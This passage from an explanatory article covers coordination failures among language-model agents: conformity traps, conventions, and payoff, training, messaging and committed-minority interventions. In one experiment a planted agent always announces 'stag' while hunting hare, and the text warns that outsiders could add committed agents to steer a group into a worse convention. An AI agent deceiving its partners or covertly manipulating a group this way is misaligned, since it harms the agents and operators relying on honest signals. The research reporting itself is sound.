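The models did much better. The weakest-link game was the easiest of the six, with 64% of results close to the best outcome. The figure was 0.5% in a game where agents shared a pool of resources and 2.4% in one where they contributed to public goods. The gap is unsurprising because those two games are dilemmas, in which an agent always gains by taking more or giving less.

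The comparison with people is loose, however. The standard prompt told agents that the best outcome was for everyone to choose 10. An alternative prompt omitted that sentence but still described the challenge as coordinating on high effort, and Kumar and colleagues found that the change made no difference. The agents also played only five rounds, which may be too few for effort to decline. The result shows that many models can find the better equilibrium when the instructions point to it, but agents in a real workflow may have to work out for themselves that it exists.

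Doing well in the weakest-link game is also an imperfect sign of good teamwork. Kumar and colleagues had the same models work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that put more effort into the game produced slightly more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and scored lower on quality. To find out whether a particular team is stuck, an operator should therefore test that team on its own task, with its own prompts.

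Prompts can greatly change how often agents cooperate. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) prompted copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with different personality types and had them play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Agents with "thinking" personalities cooperated 22% of the time, and those with "feeling" personalities 76%. Two agents that always defected would each score 20 over the whole game, a third of the 60 they would each get by always cooperating. But constant defection is a bad equilibrium only if cooperation can be an equilibrium too, so a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether agents are stuck in one. If both players know that round 20 is the last, each gains by defecting in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in round 19, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

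### Groups held in place by conformity

A group whose agents copy the majority can get stuck even when there are no payoffs. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". In the main experiments, each group had 50 agents running on the same model. At each step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt didn't include the agent's own previous answer.

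The state of the group is *m*, the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the total. It is 1 if everyone holds the first opinion, −1 if everyone holds the second, and 0 if they are evenly split. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion closely followed this formula for almost all models and opinion pairs:

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

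Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning, positive if it favours the first opinion. Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the first opinion about 60% of the time. If about 48 of the 50 agents hold the second opinion, that chance falls to about 3.5%, because conformity outweighs the leaning.

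Once every agent has updated, the average opinion will be close to 2P(*m*) − 1, so the group can settle only where *m* = tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)). In this example, the equation has two stable solutions, at about 0.97 and −0.93, and a third, at about −0.20, that is the border between their basins of attraction. If more than about 60% of the agents start with the opinion the model disfavours, the group will tend to end up near −0.93 and stay there. With a stronger leaning, such as *h* = 0.3, the only solution is near 0.99, and the group drifts back to the favoured opinion even from −0.93.

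In general, a group can stay stuck only if *β* is above 1 and the size of *h* is below this boundary, where artanh is the inverse of tanh:

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

With *β* = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27, which lies between the two cases. Random choices, like the rare errors described earlier, would eventually get any finite group unstuck, though this could take an extremely long time for a large group.

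De Marzo and colleagues estimated *β* and *h* for each pair of opinions in each model. More than 60% of the pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then ran the restart test on 20 random pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of its agents holding the disfavoured opinion. Groups inside the boundary tended to keep that opinion, and groups outside it returned to the favoured one.

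The starting state clearly affected groups of Gemma 3 27B agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Evenly split groups always moved to self-identification. When 70% of the agents began with biological classification, some groups settled on it and others on self-identification. When 90% began with it, nearly all groups stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always returned to renewable energy.

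A group inside the boundary also shows *hysteresis*, which means that its present state depends on past pressure as well as present conditions. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, then removed them. The original agents switched to that position and kept it after the removal, although they had no memory of the added agents. The list of current opinions was enough to preserve the effect. On the topic of energy, even 225 agents that always supported one position had no lasting influence.

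The trap isn't specific to one prompt, since the S-shaped curve appeared with five wordings, although some opinion pairs may cross the boundary when the wording changes. Larger models tended to follow the majority somewhat more than smaller ones from the same family, so scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem. But the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in models that offered it, and the agents saw only a list of opinions without arguments, so agents that can reason and discuss may conform less.

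These groups are stuck, but not in bad equilibria as defined here. The agents had no payoffs, so "worse" means only that the group's opinion went against the model's leaning. For pairs that are matters of taste, such as cats and dogs, neither answer is better. For the political questions, calling the outcome worse assumes that the model's leaning was right.

### Disfavoured words and fragmented networks

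In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents meet in random pairs and choose one of two words. Both agents gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't, so the payoffs made neither word a better convention. Agents remembered up to five recent meetings. The researchers measured how four models would respond to each of the 1,365 possible memories, which let them simulate very large groups without calling the model at every step.

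Groups sometimes settled on the word their members had initially favoured less. With the pair "straight" and "gay", individual Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "straight" before their first meeting, but groups of six or more usually converged on "gay". This reversal is possible because an agent's response to its first few successes and failures can differ from its initial leaning. Testing agents one at a time, with empty memories, would miss the reversal. But either word gives everyone 100 points per meeting once the whole group uses it, so the payoff ratio is 1 and the group isn't in a bad equilibrium.

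The results also show how a restart test can mislead. In small groups, early luck could make either word win. In large groups that started with empty memories and reached agreement, the same word won every time, even for some models and word pairs where Flint and colleagues calculated that both outcomes were stable. In those cases, the empty-memory start lay in one word's basin of attraction, so running a large group from it a thousand times would never reveal the other equilibrium. To find it, an operator has to start some groups with memories of using the other word.

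Fragmented groups come closer to the strict definition. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports 432 simulations in which 16 agents, each linked to three neighbours, tried to agree on one of ten letters. Agents again earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The simulations covered eight networks and memories of 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Centralised networks, including those with tight local clusters, kept more competing letters than decentralised ones. With longer memory, centralised networks settled sooner, but into groups using different letters, while decentralised networks took longer to settle.

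No letter earns more points than another, but agreement earns more than fragmentation. Suppose an agent on the edge of a cluster shares a letter with two neighbours but not the third. It doesn't know which neighbour it will meet next, and it averages (100 + 100 − 50)/3, or 50 points. If it switches to the third neighbour's letter, its average falls to 0. If the whole network used one letter, the agent would get 100, so its payoff ratio is 0.5. Agents that already match all their neighbours would lose nothing. A fragmented network is therefore a bad equilibrium if every agent shares a letter with at least two of its three neighbours.

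The joint change has to last long enough to change what these agents expect. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the agents' choices closely matched *fictitious play*, a rule under which an agent expects its partners to do what they have recently done and chooses the best response. If such an agent remembers its last ten interactions, and its partners used the old letter in all of them, it must see the new letter at least six times before switching becomes its best choice. An operator who ended the joint change after two or three interactions could wrongly conclude that the better equilibrium was unstable.

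## Moving agents to a better equilibrium

An operator who finds a group in a bad equilibrium can change the agents' payoffs, how they learn, what they tell each other or who belongs to the group. Changing the payoffs is a natural place to start, because the operator can calculate the effect in advance and doesn't need to retrain anything.

### Changing the payoffs

In the original Stag Hunt table, the main deterrent to hunting stag is the loss of 1.2 when the partner doesn't join in. The operator can insure agents against part of this loss by paying 0.4 to any agent that hunts stag alone. The loss then falls to 0.8, which, as calculated earlier, lowers the threshold from 0.55 to 0.44 and makes all-Stag risk-dominant. Once every agent hunts stag, none hunts alone, so the operator pays nothing.

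Paying each hunter a bonus of 0.5 for each successful hunt could have the same effect on the threshold, but it would cost the operator more. A pair that hunted stag together for 1,000 rounds would collect 1,000 in bonuses, while an insured pair would collect nothing.

With insurance of 0.4, all-Hare is still an equilibrium, because an agent that tries Stag alone still loses 0.8. In a group of 100, about 45 agents would have to try Stag together to leave it, instead of the 55 needed without insurance. To remove the bad equilibrium, the operator has to pay slightly more than 1.2, which makes Stag the better choice whatever the partner does. If the agents meet in random pairs and one more of them switches each round, the payments add up to about 2,000 by the time all 100 hunt stag. The group then earns 100 more per round than it did before, so it makes up the cost in 20 rounds. The operator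 could cut the cost to about 1,300 by stopping the payments once 60 agents hunt stag, since Stag is then the better choice without insurance.

The scheme requires the operator to tell a real attempt from a fake one. In the checking game from the previous section, the operator would compensate agents that check when their partners don't, and an agent could collect the money by checking carelessly. The scheme also requires agents to respond to payoffs, and some language models in that game did so only loosely.

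### Changing the learner

Reward randomization and learning rules that seek the highest total payoff, both described earlier, change how agents learn without changing the real game. A simpler method is to make an agent *prosocial* by training it on a mixture of its own reward and its partner's. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses the score (1 − *α*) × own reward + *α* × partner's reward. An agent with *α* = 0 is selfish, and one with *α* = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally.

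If each agent weights its own payoff and the other's equally, a mismatch in the original Stag Hunt scores −0.6 for both. The stag hunter counts only half of its own loss, and the hare hunter counts half of the loss it caused. The probability of the other agent hunting stag that would justify doing the same falls from 0.55 to 0.6/2.2, or 0.27.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent more prosocial enlarges the basin of attraction of all-Stag, so an operator who controls only one of the two can still help. In their simulations of pairs, one prosocial agent worked almost as well as two. Results were less consistent in groups of five. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could make a large difference, but even several sometimes failed to help when every agent played with every other, or when the reward depended on the lowest effort in the group.

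Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit if the game is not a Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, an agent that weights both players' payoffs equally scores cooperation with a defector as (−0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.5 and mutual defection as 0. It therefore keeps cooperating and loses 0.5 every round.

Agents can also learn a better convention from examples. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) trained agents in simulation to earn rewards while matching a small set of recorded actions from the group they would join. In a traffic simulation with ten agents, some ordinary training runs settled on driving on the left and others on the right. A few recorded actions per agent steered training to the side the group used, although they were too few to teach the agents to drive by imitation alone. In a Stag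 Hunt environment, the method found conventions that ordinary training rarely reached.

An operator could train agents on recordings from a group that already follows the better convention, but recordings of hare hunters would just as effectively teach them to hunt hare. Constant pressure to imitate can also create equilibria that the real game doesn't have. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five agents who each want to match the others. If training forces one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B. Their safeguard is to reduce the weight on imitation as training goes on.

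Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents with different degrees of risk aversion to play a Stag Hunt on a 9-by-9 grid in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Two stag hunters got 4 each from an encounter, a hare hunter always got 2, and a lone stag hunter got nothing, so agents that learn to hunt stag may give up a guaranteed payoff. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a team return near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20.

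The researchers then made one partner repeat a fixed action at random moments. Stag pairs lost a much larger share of their return than hare pairs, but this measure compares each pair with its own error-free performance. A stag pair would have to lose two-thirds of its return before it did worse than a hare pair, so all-Stag can still be the better choice if errors are occasional. The trade-off is not always this sharp. In *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, moderately risk-averse agents did about as well as the others in normal play. They kept 60–80% of their performance when the partner acted wrongly 30% of the time, while less risk-averse agents kept under 40%.

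Making only some agents less cautious can split the group. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) analyses a two-player game in which each player gets 4 if both take the risk and 2 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. An agent that cares only about its average payoff needs to be 67% confident that its partner will take the risk before it does so itself. If the operator makes some of these agents strongly risk-seeking (*β* = 2 in the earlier formula), their threshold drops to 2%.

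If the operator changes between about 4% and 33% of a large group, the changed agents play risky in the long run and the rest play safe. With 30% changed, the risky players average 1.2 and the safe players 2.3, for an overall average of 1.97. This is slightly worse than if everyone had played safe, and less than half of the 4 that each agent could have had. Making the changed agents even more risk-seeking doesn't help, because there are too few of them.

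In a group of 100, changing 34 agents is enough to make the best equilibrium stochastically stable, whereas adding new risk-seeking agents would take 51. But this is again a long-run result, because another 33 agents besides the 34 must play risky by mistake before the rest find it worthwhile, and that could take an extremely long time. An operator who wants results soon would need to change at least 67 agents, because the others will then follow without any mistakes.

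### Letting agents talk

*Cheap talk* is communication that doesn't affect payoffs and isn't binding. It can help in a Stag Hunt because the message "I will hunt stag" is *self-committing*. If the partner believes it and hunts stag, the speaker gets 1 by keeping its word and 0 by breaking it. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a speaker whose partner believes its promise to cooperate gains 0.5 by defecting.

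A listener should also consider whether a hare hunter would send the same message. In the original Stag Hunt, a hare hunter has no reason to, since it gets 0 whatever its partner hunts. In the risky-or-safe game above, an agent that intends to play safe gains by announcing "risky", because it gets 3 if its partner takes the risk and 2 otherwise. The message is still self-committing, but the listener has less reason to believe it.

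Language models can respond strongly to such messages. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) cites an experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou in which a one-word broadcast raised cooperation in a four-player Stag Hunt from 0% to 96.7%. El Mir and colleagues used the same game to test the effect of unreliable messages. Each agent got 10 if all four hunted stag, 3 for hunting hare, and 0 for joining a stag hunt that failed. In the main experiments, four different open-weight models played five-round games together, with 20 games per condition.

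With no deceiver in the group, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then made one agent announce "stag" every time and always hunt hare, which made success impossible because a stag hunt needed all four. The other three hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents usually gave up for good after the first betrayal and had an average payoff of 2.42 per round. Qwen and Llama agents usually kept trying and averaged 0.45. When a group needs every member, talking can't make it succeed if one refuses to take part, and the most trusting agents earn the least.

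El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages the agents could see, this time with no deceiver. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

| Messages each agent saw | Agents knew the limits | Agents did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's (which saw all) | 0% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that agents did worse because they knew about the restriction, not because they missed messages. That is plausible, but the prompts in the right-hand column also left out the number of players. Success rose from 70% to 100% even when agents saw every message, so the change in the prompt had a separate effect. An agent that doesn't know about a fourth hunter has no reason to worry about what that hunter will do. Showing every agent all the messages is safer than hiding the fact that some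 are missing, since agents may find out later.

A group can tolerate more unreliability if it can succeed without everyone cooperating. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in a Stag Hunt where three hunters out of five were enough. The researchers secretly reversed some agents' choices, and the reversed choices were the ones that other agents saw and that counted in the game. The hunt succeeded 97% of the time with one agent in five reversed and 12% with four reversed. In the latter case, it would have succeeded 78% of the time if the agents' original choices had counted, so most of the collapse came from the reversals themselves rather than a loss of trust. However, the researchers had prompted the agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium, which may have kept them choosing Stag, and they didn't run a comparison without reversals.

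Letting agents watch each other is a different intervention from letting them talk. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) prevented ten copies of a small Qwen model from sending messages and varied whose past actions each could see. This hardly mattered in the Stag Hunt, because the agents found the better equilibrium under almost any arrangement, so the experiment doesn't show whether observation would help a group leave the worse one. In a public-goods game, where each agent gains by contributing less, the group did best when agents couldn't see each other's actions, because observation mainly spread low contributions.

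### Adding a committed minority

A *committed minority* is a set of agents that use one convention whatever the others do. The *critical mass* is the smallest share of such agents that makes the rest of the group switch to their convention.

To see how a minority can be enough, suppose every ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. If 25% of the group is committed to a new name, about one ordinary agent in ten will have met at least three committed agents among its last five partners. Those agents switch, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. In a large group, the critical mass under this rule is just under 17%. The critical mass is the same for moving the original Stag Hunt from Hare to Stag, because reaching the 54.5% threshold also takes at least three stag hunters out of five.

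*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) first used a similar game to show how a convention forms among language models. Groups of 24 agents met in random pairs and chose from ten names, with the same points and five-meeting memory as in the two-word game described earlier. The prompt didn't mention a wider group. At first several names were about equally popular, but one soon took over. Three of the four models reached a shared name within about 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer.

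For the tipping tests, the researchers used two names and started each group in complete agreement on one of them. The critical mass of committed agents ranged from 2%, about one agent in 48, to 67%, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their name with no committed agents. The range was this wide because the models are biased toward certain names. In one test, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85% of the time, but when the names in its memory were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An unbiased agent would have produced the same figure in both cases.

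Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known experiment from their training data and reproduced its result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) point out that the models, when asked, described the game as one against a single partner. If each agent had followed the strategy the models gave, which was to keep the first name that worked, different pairs would have kept different names and the group would never have agreed. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why agents gave up a successful name under pressure from a minority. The reply makes a memorised outcome unlikely, but the models may still have learned general habits, such as copying a partner after a mismatch.

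Shared preferences may also explain part of the agreement. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that agents shown the same list of names tended to agree without much negotiation. When each agent saw the names in a different order, agents running on seven of the eight models still agreed, but took one and a half to two and a half times as long. Those running on the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the order, so this problem affects their results less. The benchmark also tests committed minorities of 10–40%, compared with a critical mass of 21–25% in human groups. However, it rates only the formation of conventions as a robust finding, so an operator shouldn't assume that the human figure applies to agents.

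The critical mass also depends on which convention is replacing which. *Indirect tipping* reports that, in large simulated groups based on a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could replace one emotion word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible in one direction, however large the committed group was. Moving to a third convention first was sometimes easier, and occasionally the only way to make the change, but fewer than 10% of such routes needed less total commitment than the direct change.

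None of these conventions had a higher payoff than the others. The experiments show that committed agents can move a group, but they don't measure how much a higher payoff would help.

The same method can push a group into a worse convention, and this may even be easier. In the earlier count of mistakes, 46 hare hunters in a group of 100 were enough to overturn all-Stag, while overturning all-Hare took 55 stag hunters. An operator can't remove this weakness by choosing not to use committed agents, because an outsider could still add some. Operators should therefore control who can join the group, watch for agents that never adapt, and test a good convention against several alternatives. Several are needed because, as *Indirect tipping* shows, a convention that resists one alternative may give way easily to another.

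### Choosing an intervention and withdrawing it

The choice of method depends on why the agents are stuck and what the operator controls. If the agents only doubt each other and can all exchange messages, an announcement is the easiest thing to try. If they would join in but fear losing out if the attempt fails, insurance addresses that directly, provided the operator can verify attempts. Retraining makes more sense for an operator who controls most of the group and expects it to face many similar games. A committed minority is useful when the operator can add agents but can't change the existing ones. It is also the hardest method to plan, because the critical mass varies so much, and in a Stag Hunt each committed agent loses 1.2 whenever it meets a hare hunter. If the underlying game is a dilemma, any change to the payoffs or rules has to be permanent.

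Agreement while the support is in place doesn't prove that the new equilibrium is stable. To test stability, the operator should end the payments, remove any special instructions and committed agents, and wait until the remaining agents remember only rounds played without support. If each agent remembers its last ten meetings, each needs at least ten more. Because of hysteresis, a group may keep its new behaviour after the support ends, but the operator should measure this only among the ordinary agents, since committed ones would inflate the result.

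Removing committed agents too early can leave the group on a convention nobody intended. In *Indirect tipping*, when three conventions were available, removing these agents early could shorten the intervention in 66–84% of cases, but in 3–13% of cases the group ended up on the third convention. The operator should therefore check what the agents earn as well as whether they agree.

The last check is to disturb the group, preferably in a copy of the system. With insurance of 0.4, a group of 100 stag hunters can recover after 55 of them switch to Hare by mistake, compared with only 45 without insurance. An operator could make 20 agents hunt hare for a few rounds, then 40, and see whether the group returns to Stag each time. The test is worth repeating whenever a new model replaces the old one, because the new agents may have a different tipping point.
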